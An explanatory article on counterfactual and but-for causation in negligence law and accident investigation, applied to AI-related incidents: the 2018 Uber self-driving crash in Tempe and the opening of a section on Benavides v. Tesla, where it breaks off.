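# Counterfactual questions in AI incident investigations and liability

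## But-for causation, foreseeability and the untaken precaution

Counterfactual questions, about what would have happened if some past fact had been different, come up after almost every serious incident involving an AI system. The past fact is often a safeguard configuration, meaning the settings that decide which protections run, when they trigger and what they do. When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, or a chatbot user commits suicide, people want to know whether the harm would still have happened if the developer had configured a safeguard differently, and whether anyone should have seen the need for that beforehand. Courts need answers before they can order a company to pay for the harm. Accident investigators and regulators ask related questions for their own purposes.

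The tools for answering counterfactual questions about AI incidents are much older than AI. Most come from negligence law, a branch of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that lets an injured person recover money from someone whose carelessness caused the injury. The plaintiff, the person suing, must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by failing to take the care the law requires, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Under a standard Massachusetts jury instruction, *Motor Vehicle Negligence* (2024), a negligent defendant owes the plaintiff nothing unless the negligence caused or worsened the injuries.

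### Breach and the Hand formula

Judges and juries assess breach from the standpoint of someone who does not yet know how things will turn out. They ask about foreseeability, that is, whether a reasonable person would have anticipated that kind of harm before it happened, and about what it would have taken to guard against it. Judge Learned Hand put this weighing into algebra in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeal over a barge that sank in New York harbor with its cargo of flour. The barge had broken loose from its pier while its attendant, the bargee, was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the injury if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who skips the precaution is negligent if

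B < P × L.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a barge moored in a harbor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking loose on a given day, and that a runaway barge does $200,000 of damage on average. P × L is then $200 a day, so if an attendant costs $50 a day (B), leaving the barge unattended is careless. On a quiet river where the chance is 1 in 10,000, P × L falls to $20 and the owner may reasonably save the $50. Strictly, B should be compared with the expected losses that the precaution would prevent. If an attendant could avert only a fifth of the damage in the harbor, the benefit would be $40 a day, and the owner could reasonably go without one there too.

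Hand did no such arithmetic himself. He observed that the danger grows in a storm or a crowded harbor, and that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that the company should have had someone aboard during working hours, given the short days of January 1944 and the wartime traffic that constantly shifted the barges.

P in the formula is the probability before the accident, so the barge's sinking does not raise it. A precaution can therefore be worth taking even if it would not have prevented the accident, and a precaution that nobody had reason to take might have saved the cargo. This is why breach and causation are separate questions. David Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, illustrates the difference between looking ahead and looking back with everyday speech. People looking ahead ask whether something will be enough, as when a driver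 wonders if the fuel will last to the next station, while people looking back ask whether something was needed. For example, "Did I wake you?" means "Would you have gone on sleeping if I hadn't dropped my shoe?"

### The but-for test and Robertson's method

Under the law's but-for test, conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without that conduct. In an ordinary civil case the plaintiff has to prove this, usually to the standard of "more likely than not", a probability above one half. English law uses the same standard. *Causation* (2021), by the law firm Stewarts, explains that what "would have" happened means what would have happened on the balance of probabilities. A plaintiff can fail to meet this standard if a safeguard would only have cut the risk by a third. Some legal systems ease the burden by presuming causation until the defendant disproves it.

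The but-for test is often easy to use. Robertson gives the example of a man who hurts himself by misusing a product and sues because it had no adequate warning. If he admits he would not have read a warning, the judge will probably end the case there. A speeding driver who hits a pedestrian may argue that the car could not have stopped in time even at the legal speed, and a jury then has to decide whether that is true.

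Harder cases need more care in setting up the but-for question. Robertson, a law professor at the University of Texas, published a method for this in 1997 and condensed it to four steps in a 2009 article. It helps to count answering the question as a fifth step, because plaintiffs often fail there for lack of evidence.

1. Name the injury.
2. Name the conduct that the plaintiff says was wrongful.
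3. Imagine the same events with that conduct corrected just far enough to stop being negligent, and change nothing else.
4. Ask whether the injury would still have occurred.
5. Answer from the evidence, on the balance of probabilities.

Step 3 is the most important because it fixes what the imagined alternative contains. Wright and Puppe (2016) ask, in *Causation*, how fast a driver would have been going if he had not been doing ten miles an hour over the limit, or whether he would have been playing golf instead. Under Robertson's rule, he is on the same road at the same moment, driving at the legal speed. Step 3 adds what lawyers call the untaken precaution, the specific measure that someone is said to have wrongly failed to take.

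The standard English illustration is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, reported in 1969. Wiss-Carline (2026) recounts the facts in *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*. Three night-watchmen came to a London emergency department at about 8 a.m. on 1 January 1966. They had been vomiting since drinking tea at about five. The doctor on duty did not see them, but told the nurse by telephone that they should go home and contact their own doctors. One of them, Mr Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later, and his widow sued.

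Under the five steps, the injury is the death and the wrongful conduct is the failure to examine and treat the patient. Correcting that conduct only as far as the law required gives an ordinarily careful hospital, which sees the patient, admits him and works out what is wrong in the usual time. The correction does not assume that the hospital suspects arsenic as soon as he arrives. On the evidence, there was little or no chance that such a hospital could have given him the antidote before he died, so the judge dismissed the claim despite finding a clear breach of duty.

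Many readers find that result uncomfortable, because the doctor behaved just as badly as if the patient had been curable. Robertson reports that scholars are split. Those who see tort law as a way of giving people efficient incentives can largely do without causation. Those who see it as righting a wrong between two people need causation to explain why this defendant must answer to this plaintiff. Courts have mostly sided with the second group, and not only in arsenic cases. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, a nurse practitioner attributed a patient's shortness of breath to asthma and allergies at three visits, when the patient had blood clots in her lungs. The jury found that the missed diagnosis was negligent but had not caused her later illness and death, apparently because it believed a defense expert who testified that the clots were long-standing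 and that a diagnosis at those visits would have come too late.

### When the evidence runs out, and how the choice of precaution matters

In *Barnett* the evidence showed what would have happened, but in the Second Circuit's *New York Cent. R. v. Grimstad* (1920) there was almost no such evidence. Angell Grimstad was captain of a barge lying at a Brooklyn pier when a tug bumped it. His wife came out of the cabin and saw him in the water about ten feet away, holding up his hands. He could not swim. She ran back for a small line, but he had gone under by the time she returned. The jury found the railroad that owned the barge negligent for carrying no life-preservers, and gave a verdict for the widow.

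The appeals court reversed. It noted that life-preservers are worn before a person enters the water and would have been useless to him, so it read the claim as one about life buoys, which people throw. It said the widow had to prove that she would have reached a buoy sooner than she had reached the line and thrown it where he could seize it, that he would have seized it, and that it would have kept him from drowning. No evidence addressed any of these points, and the judges concluded that the jury had been guessing.

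A chain of steps like this is less likely to succeed than it looks. If each of the four steps had an 80 percent chance of going well, given that the earlier ones had, the chance of all four would be about 41 percent, below the 50 percent line. At 85 percent each it would be about 52 percent, and the widow would win. Nobody could have estimated the chances that precisely from what she saw in a few seconds on deck. The court may seem too strict, since the missing buoy is also the reason nobody will ever know whether it would have saved her husband, and the person who left it off the barge gets the benefit of the doubt. That objection is about who should bear the burden of proof.

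The court also remarked in passing that a jury might well conclude that a rail along the deck, or a light near an open hatch, would have kept someone from falling in the dark. If the untaken precaution is a rail, the causal question no longer depends on a rescue, only on whether the rail would have kept the man aboard. The answer can therefore change when the plaintiff names a different omission, even though the man, the barge and the water are the same.

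A plaintiff's lawyer therefore has reason to pick the precaution with the best causal story, but must also prove breach. A more drastic precaution would more surely have prevented the harm, but it is harder to argue that a careful defendant would have taken it. A rule that only swimmers may work on barges would have kept Grimstad out of the water, though it is difficult to picture a court in 1920 calling the lack of such a rule negligent. A buoy is cheap and easy to defend as a reasonable requirement, but it is uncertain whether one would have saved him. The same trade-off arises in disputes over which safeguard a company should have had.

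The injury needs to be specified as carefully as the precaution. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand treated the bargee's absence as a cause of only part of the loss. The barge broke adrift and hit a tanker, whose propeller holed her, and she then filled and sank. Hand saw no ground for saying that a bargee on board would have prevented the breakaway, because the two men who had retied the mooring lines would probably have ignored any protest he made. But after the collision the bargee would have gone below, seen the leak and called for help, and two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep the barge afloat. So the owner recovered in full for the collision damage but only two thirds of the sinking damage. To reach this result, the court also had to judge how other people would have responded to a warning.

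### Two causes, each enough on its own

The but-for test fails in one well-known type of case. For example, a railroad carelessly starts a fire that merges with another fire of unknown origin, and together they burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The house would have burned without the railroad's fire, so on a literal reading of the test the railroad did not cause the loss. The same reasoning rules out the other fire, so neither counts as a cause.

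Cases of this sort reach the courts. Robertson describes a Florida case in which a policeman was shot twice, a split second apart, and either wound would have killed him. His bulletproof vest should have stopped the bullet to the chest, but it did not cover his abdomen, where the other bullet hit. The trial judge ruled for the vest's maker because the officer would have died anyway. The appeals court rejected that reasoning but ruled for the maker on other grounds. Failures to act can overlap in the same way. In a 1928 Alabama case, a rental company had leased out a car with no brakes, and the driver hit the plaintiff without ever pressing the pedal. Neither working brakes nor pressing the pedal would have prevented the accident on its own. The court cleared the company, and its reasoning would have cleared the driver too. The pattern can arise wherever a safeguard works only if two parties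 both do their jobs.

American lawyers have tried two main repairs. The older one is the substantial-factor test, which comes from the Restatements of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summaries of case law. The Second Restatement allowed a jury to treat negligence as a substantial factor in a harm if the negligence and another force were both actively operating and each was sufficient alone to cause the harm. Robertson thinks the test is useful within those limits. Courts soon applied it well beyond them, and some now use it as the general test of causation. In California, jurors ask whether the conduct contributed more than trivially to the harm.

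Critics say that the phrase "substantial factor" gives jurors little guidance. *The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* (Weigand, 2019) quotes another scholar's remark that the substantial-factor test is less a test than "an incantation". Weigand later represented the defendants in *Doull v. Foster*, where the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court largely agreed with the critics. The plaintiffs wanted the substantial-factor instruction because several people's conduct might have contributed to the death. The court replied that a harm can have any number of but-for causes, so the presence of several is no reason to drop the but-for test. It also worried that the word "substantial" could lead jurors to demand more of a plaintiff than but-for causation does, or to punish serious carelessness without asking whether the harm would have happened anyway. The court kept the substantial-factor test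 for now in asbestos and toxic-exposure cases, since plaintiffs there can seldom show which exposure made the difference. For two-fires cases, it wrote a special instruction that uses the fires as an example. A separate opinion defended the substantial-factor test as fairer and said it had worked well in practice, so the question is not settled.

Wright (1985) proposed the other, more exact repair in *Causation in Tort Law*, building on earlier work by the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", conduct is a cause if it was a necessary member of some set of conditions that actually existed and were together sufficient for the harm. In the railroad case, one such set contains the railroad's fire, the house, oxygen, dry fuel and the wind, but not the other fire. These conditions are enough to burn the house down,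 but would not be without the railroad's fire, so that fire is a cause. The same reasoning makes the other fire a cause too. When only one sufficient set existed, the NESS test and the but-for test agree.

Wright and Puppe argue that the NESS test also separates causes that reinforce each other from causes that arrive too late. If one fire burns a house down before a second fire reaches it, no complete set of sufficient conditions includes the second fire, because the house was no longer standing when it arrived. The test can also handle contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient alone. If three people vote for a harmful measure that needs two votes, each vote belongs to a pair that is enough to pass it.

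Robertson objects that this test counts too many people as causes. He imagines eight people who separately and carelessly lean on a parked car at a mountain overlook until it rolls over the edge. Seven of them each supply 33 percent of the force needed, and the eighth, Harriet, supplies one percent. Any three of the others make 99 percent, so Harriet completes a sufficient set and counts as a cause. Robertson thinks she plainly should not, and he is criticizing the Third Restatement, which uses sets in much the same way. The drafters accept that she was a cause but then excuse her because her contribution was trivial. Both sides would excuse Harriet from liability, but they disagree over whether that is a finding of fact or a judgment about fairness. In a trial, the difference affects what a jury hears and what an expert can testify about.

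Neither repair helps in a case like *Grimstad*, because we still have to know whether a buoy would have prevented the drowning before we can say that its absence belonged to a set of conditions sufficient for the death.

### Proximate cause and superseding cause

Every harm has countless but-for causes, most of them innocent. For example, Grimstad would not have drowned in Brooklyn if nobody had ordered the sugar. Proximate cause legally limits which factual consequences of a breach a defendant is liable for. Despite the name, it has little to do with physics or nearness in time. Under the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's version, the harm must fall within the foreseeable risk that made the conduct negligent, and the court describes the inquiry as one of policy and practical judgment.

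A stock classroom example is an adult who hands a loaded gun to a small child. If the child shoots a playmate, the adult is liable. If the child drops the gun and breaks the playmate's toe, the adult's act is still a but-for cause of the injury, but it was careless because of the danger of a shooting, so the claim for the broken toe fails.

Foreseeability enters a negligence case twice. At the breach stage, the issue is whether some kind of harm was likely enough to call for a precaution. At the proximate-cause stage, it is whether the harm that occurred was of that kind. The answer often depends on how broadly one describes the harm. It is easy to foresee that someone might fall off a barge and drown, but not that a tug will bump this barge and its captain will fall in while his wife is in the cabin. Courts generally require the defendant to have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact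 sequence of events, but lawyers can still argue about what the type was.

A superseding cause is a later act by someone else, or by the victim, that the law treats as ending the defendant's responsibility, even though the breach remains a factual cause. Wright and Puppe describe it as a case where the harm came about only because some other, highly unexpected cause intervened. An expected intervention usually doesn't end responsibility, especially when the precaution was meant to guard against it. A warehouse guard who leaves the door unlocked cannot easily point to the thief as a superseding cause, even though the theft was deliberate and criminal, because the lock was there to keep thieves out. Hand reasoned similarly in *Carroll Towing*, where he thought a bargee should have been aboard partly because somebody else was likely to handle the lines carelessly in a busy harbor.

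The essay *Proximate Cause Explained* sets out the skeptical view of the legal realists, an American school of the early twentieth century, that "proximate cause" is a label judges put on a moral conclusion they have already reached. Wright and Puppe also regard limits such as proximate cause as normative, but conclude that courts should state them openly as rules about responsibility and keep the word "cause" for the factual question. On either view, a court that rules that a victim's own act or a stranger's crime broke the chain of causation is making a judgment about responsibility, which technical evidence about the safeguard cannot settle.

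### Courts, accident investigators and regulators

Courts use these tests to decide whether one party must pay another for an injury. The US National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, investigates transport accidents to prevent future ones, and it does not assign liability. It issues a finding of "probable cause", which is easily confused with the legal term "proximate cause". Federal law bars the Board's reports from damages suits, although litigants can use its staff's factual findings. Because a probable-cause finding makes nobody liable, investigators can name several contributing factors, including lawful conduct and failures by people whom no plaintiff could sue. They can also recommend a safeguard without showing that it would more likely than not have changed the outcome.

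Regulators mainly consider future risk across a whole product line or industry. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can seek a recall when a vehicle defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety, without proving that the defect caused any particular crash. In 1920, an investigator could have recommended a rail, a light and a buoy together for Grimstad's barge, and a regulator could have required a buoy on every barge in the harbor because buoys save some of the people who fall in. Grimstad's widow, however, had to prove that a buoy would have saved her husband.

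## Uber's Tempe crash and the braking system that was switched off

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash involving a self-driving vehicle. The car was a modified Volvo XC90, which comes with automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set it up so that Volvo's braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Whether Herzberg would have lived with that braking on is a but-for question about how a safeguard was configured. Investigators had unusually good evidence for answering it because the car had recorded what its sensors detected and how its software responded.

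The fullest account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board's investigators had video of the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

### The last six seconds

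Vasquez was on her second lap of a test route, and the car was going about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. The software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to classify each object and predict its path. It first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The NTSB reconstructed what followed.

| Time before impact | Speed | Category | Predicted path and response |
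|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | about 44.8 mph | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
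| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; a one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | The hold ends; an alert sounds and the software plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

The car lost a little speed before the impact only because it was approaching a right turn. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after hitting Herzberg.

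The software tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use her past movement to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

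The one-second hold, which Uber called "action suppression," was deliberate. It applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about 70 percent of the force of gravity, or braking that came on very abruptly. The engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. During the hold, the software rechecked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not warn her that the hold had started. When it ended, the software braked as hard as Uber allowed only if that would avoid the collision. If a collision was unavoidable, it sounded an alert and slowed gently.

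Removing the hold alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. Uber also capped how quickly the car could increase its braking, and a rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds suggests that braking within that cap from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph.

### What Volvo's braking would have done

Volvo's system, sold as City Safety, warns the driver of an impending collision and then brakes if the driver does nothing. The version on this car could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It was on when a person was driving and turned off when Uber's software took control. Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons for turning it off. Uber's radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

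For the investigation, Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded. Its engineers did not know exactly how Herzberg had moved, so they ran 20 variations of her walking speed and crossing angle based on the video. In the simulation, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even with no response from the driver, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

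Volvo chose the 20 variations to cover the range of uncertainty, and nobody weighted them by likelihood, so avoiding a collision in 17 of them does not imply an 85 percent chance of avoiding it. The three remaining impacts would probably not have killed her, since a car at 10 mph has about a fifteenth of the energy it has at 39 mph. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the braking system would have prevented her death than that it would have prevented the collision.

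The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, and it came from a company with an interest in its product looking good. City Safety's pedestrian function worked up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the braking would have started. Volvo's specification was a reduction of at most 28 mph before hitting a pedestrian, so a car braking from 39 mph would still hit at 11 mph or more. The simulated impact speeds may therefore be a little optimistic.

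Physical tests support the general conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing center, sent a standard 2017 XC90 at the right speed toward a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided it or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test program, had found that a Volvo sedan with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. The NTSB concluded from the evidence only that a standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

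A standard XC90, however, does not have Uber's radars. Robertson's third step requires imagining the same test car on the same road with Uber's conduct corrected just far enough, and simply leaving City Safety on would have created the interference that Uber was trying to avoid. The better candidate for the untaken precaution is making the two systems compatible before testing on public roads. Uber did this after the crash by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which braking command should take priority. When it resumed road tests in December 2018, it left City Safety on. Nobody simulated the combined system in Herzberg's crash, so the causal claim rests on the assumption that City Safety would have worked as well alongside Uber's equipment as it did without it.

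Breach depends on whether a careful company would have taken that precaution in March 2018. No federal standard required automatic emergency braking, so Uber broke no vehicle rule by disabling it. The NTSB criticized Uber for removing a safeguard without fully replacing it, since Uber's own software braked less hard than City Safety and would not brake hard merely to soften an impact. The danger was easy to foresee. Uber's training covered jaywalking pedestrians, operators told investigators they routinely encountered them, and the fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

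Uber ran its own simulation using software from September 2018. The newer software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, started braking with more than four seconds left, and avoided the crash. This is useful evidence that the repairs worked. It is much weaker evidence about liability, because the newer software had several improvements and six months of further development, and Uber knew by then exactly which situation the old software had failed in.

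### What an attentive operator could have done

Vasquez's personal phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. In the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put a phone. She told investigators she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

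Tempe police concluded that an attentive operator would have avoided the crash. Four nights after it, an officer drove the same car at 5 mph toward a colleague who stood near the crash site in dark clothes with a bicycle, and saw her from 637 feet. Police then reduced that distance three times, mainly because a real driver would not be expecting anyone. According to the Phoenix New Times' *Self-Driving Uber Crash ‘Avoidable,’ Driver’s Phone Playing Video Before Woman Struck*, they found that 85 percent of motorists could have seen Herzberg from 143 feet. Braking would have given her an extra 0.57 seconds, enough to walk 2.64 feet, and she needed 2.1 feet to get clear. Heavy Duty Trucking reported another police estimate that an attentive operator could have stopped some 43 feet short of her.

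These margins are thin. At 44 mph the car covers 143 feet in 2.2 seconds. The police measured its braking at 0.92 times the force of gravity, so it needs about 70 feet to stop, which leaves the driver a little over one second to react. Marc Green, a human-factors specialist and expert witness, reports in his critique *Death By Uber Part 2* that police assumed reaction times from 0.6 to 1.25 seconds. Drivers at the slow end of that range would not have stopped in time.

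The NTSB reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Its analysts noted that drivers seldom scan outside their lane on a curve, so even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg when the radar first detected her. They therefore began their calculation 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of the curve about 243 feet away. A driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. They concluded that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

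Green disputes both findings. He points out that when the car was 637 feet away, Herzberg was probably still on the median, well to the left of where police had put their officer. Applying the police corrections to the NTSB's 350 feet gives a sight distance of about 79 feet and 1.25 seconds to react, in which case many ordinary drivers would have hit her. He adds that a pedestrian approaching from the side is hard to notice until the last moment. The reaction data also come from people driving ordinary cars, and people supervising reliable automation tend to respond more slowly.

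The criticism of the police test is fair, but Green's recalculation probably goes too far the other way. The 350-foot figure is the distance between the car and Herzberg when the radar first detected her. The NTSB reported only that the view was clear from there, so an operator might have been able to see her from farther away. Green's claim that Vasquez's looking away "had no effect on the outcome" requires that practically no attentive operator would have braked even slightly earlier. Braking could have helped without stopping the car, since the police figures suggest that half a second might have been enough for Herzberg to get clear.

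The NTSB and Green disagree partly about which imagined operator to compare Vasquez with. The NTSB compared her with an attentive driver, whereas Green compares her with someone whose attention has faded after supervising the same car around the same loop dozens of times. The but-for test favors the NTSB's comparison, since the conduct to correct in the counterfactual is her inattention. Green's comparison matters more for deciding how much to blame her.

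### The probable-cause finding and Green's criticism

The NTSB found that the probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, which it attributed to a poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's weak oversight of testing.

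The NTSB gave no rule for ranking causes, but its analysis suggests why the operator came first. The investigators expected a system under development to make errors, including misclassifying a pedestrian. They focused on whether something would catch those errors, and Uber had given that job to the operator. She probably had time to do it, but she was not looking. The investigators were more cautious about Volvo's braking, concluding that switching it off had removed a layer of protection and increased the risks of testing. That conclusion does not imply that the braking would have saved Herzberg.

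Uber's lax oversight made the inattention more likely. In fall 2017 the company cut the number of people in each car from two to one, partly to put more cars on the road. Supervisors rarely looked at video from the cameras facing operators, although the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. In a separate statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg applied the term "automation complacency" to Uber as well as to Vasquez, because the company had dropped the second person when everything seemed to be going well.

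In *Death By Uber 4*, Green agrees with almost all of the NTSB's analysis but calls its ranking of causes astonishing. The investigators wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they are more likely to become complacent as the automation performs better. They then named Vasquez, whom Uber had put in that position, as the probable cause. Green suspects that they picked the human action closest in time to the crash. He points out that this rule would not separate Vasquez from Herzberg, who was walking into the car's path at the same moment, or from the software, which appears in the statement of causes only through Uber's management. He would put Uber and Herzberg first, because they had the most time and the best opportunity to prevent the death.

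He is right that the NTSB never justified the order in which it listed the causes. His explanation for the order is a guess, as he partly concedes, and his alternative is also a judgment about responsibility. Ranking the causes by who had the best opportunity to prevent the crash may be better for prevention, but the crash data don't require it. The order still matters outside the agency, because readers who see only the first line will take "probable cause" to mean "at fault".

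### What prosecutors decided

KTAR reported that the case went to prosecutors in neighboring Yavapai County because the Maricopa County Attorney's Office had worked with Uber on a promotional campaign. In March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Sullivan Polk wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and that police should investigate Vasquez further, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

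Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. A homicide conviction would have required proof that she caused the death, while endangerment requires only that someone recklessly exposed another person to a substantial risk of death or injury. Because of the plea and the settlement, no jury decided whether an attentive operator, or Volvo's braking system if switched on, would have prevented Herzberg's death.

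### Dekker's objection to "could have" and "should have"

Some safety scientists think investigators should avoid counterfactual reasoning altogether. Sidney Dekker, who studies human error in aviation and other industries, argues that a counterfactual describes something that did not happen and so cannot explain what did. An investigator who knows the outcome sees several points where someone made the wrong choice, but the people involved usually saw only an ordinary evening at work. An investigator who writes that they "failed to" or "should have" done something is then using later knowledge to hold them to a standard that nobody was applying at the time. Experiments on hindsight, discussed with the Tumbler Ridge case, support part of this concern. Dekker would instead ask why an action made sense to the person who took it.

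Vasquez had completed the loop 73 times under computer control. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight without incident. Asking why she felt able to look away brings in this history, along with the lack of a second operator and the unreviewed in-car video, whereas saying that she should have been watching gives Uber nothing to fix except her. Uber addressed both problems when it resumed testing. It put two people in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and reports it to a supervisor.

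The inside view has limits here. Uber prohibited phone use, and operators knew it. Reliable automation explains why attention drifts, but it less fully explains streaming a show for the whole trip, which the NTSB regarded as deliberate. Dekker's objection also has much less force against the claim about Volvo's braking, which concerns a setting that engineers chose long before the crash and can be tested without guessing what anyone noticed in the final seconds. Hindsight can still distort the judgment that Uber should have left the braking on, so Uber's reasons for disabling it should be considered.

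Prevention needs counterfactuals as well. Recommending an attention monitor makes little sense unless it would have made some difference to crashes like this one.

### Leveson's and Ladkin's methods

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, shares Dekker's dislike of blame and hindsight, but her accident analysis method, CAST, gives the counterfactuals a structure. It treats an accident as the result of inadequate control over a hazardous process. The analyst maps everyone and everything that exercised control, from the software and the operator up to managers and regulators, and asks what each was responsible for, what information it received and why its decisions seemed adequate. Calling a control inadequate implies that a better one would have kept the process safe, so the method produces a list of counterfactual claims at every level.

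In the Tempe case, this approach extends the inquiry well beyond the car. The operator received no signal when the hold on braking began. Uber's managers seldom used the information available from the cameras. Arizona's committee to oversee self-driving vehicles met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Federal regulators invited companies to submit safety assessments but did not require or evaluate them.

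The RAC Foundation's *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, a guide for British policymakers, includes Leveson's approach among the methods it applies to this crash. The related journal article, *Models and methods for collision analysis*, recommends a different method, AcciMap, which charts the decisions of everyone involved. In *Actor Map and AcciMap*, Stanton and Salmon used it to look beyond the driver and pedestrian to wider influences "necessary for the collision to occur". Calling these influences necessary is also a but-for claim, even though AcciMap is meant to move the analysis away from what the driver could have done.

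Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University in Germany, makes the but-for claim explicit in his Why-Because Analysis. The investigator draws a graph of events and conditions and may connect one to another as a cause only if the effect would not have occurred in the situations most like the real one in which the supposed cause was absent. This test follows the philosopher David Lewis. A second test checks whether the listed causes were together enough to produce the effect, which is close to Wright's idea of a sufficient set. The method imposes discipline by requiring the investigator to defend each connection separately, with evidence.

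Here is the first test applied to the main candidates at Tempe, changing one thing at a time.

| What changes | Would Herzberg still have died? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's braking works alongside Uber's software | Probably not | Volvo's simulation and Thatcham's test, both of a standard car |
| The operator watches the road | Probably not, though the margin is disputed | NTSB timing analysis; police reconstruction; Green's objections |
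| Uber removes the one-second hold but keeps its braking limits | Probably yes | Rough calculation from recorded speeds |
| A second person sits in the car | Unknown | No test |
| Arizona reviews Uber's plans before allowing tests | Unknown | No test |
| Herzberg waits for the car to pass | No | None needed |

The counterfactual test separates claims that sound equally plausible. The hold on braking probably made little difference on its own to whether Herzberg died, though it looks terrible in a news story. The absence of a second operator may have mattered, but under Uber's earlier arrangement that person annotated events on a laptop during the trip and might not have been looking up either.

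Volvo's braking and an attentive operator each pass the counterfactual test, because either would probably have prevented the death on its own, unlike the corrections in the Alabama case of the car without brakes. Switching off the braking and Vasquez's inattention therefore both count as causes, and Uber cannot defend itself by showing that Vasquez could have prevented the death. The test does not rank the two causes, however. The NTSB's order of causes, Green's reversal of it and the decision to prosecute only Vasquez all depend on views about who ought to have prevented the death.

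## Benavides v. Tesla and Autopilot on a road it was not designed for

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old college student, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla.

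In the Tempe crash, Volvo's braking system would have worked regardless of where the operator was looking. In Benavides v. Tesla, most of the changes the plaintiffs said Tesla should have made could have saved Benavides only by changing what McGee did. Much of the argument was therefore about how he would have driven without Autopilot.

### What McGee and the car did

The most detailed account is the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims and experts could go to the jury. The car's Autopilot combined cruise control, which managed speed and following distance, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The driver always had to watch the road. The owner's manual warned that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the crash happened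 on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with curves, almost no lighting, and pedestrians and stopped cars along its edges.

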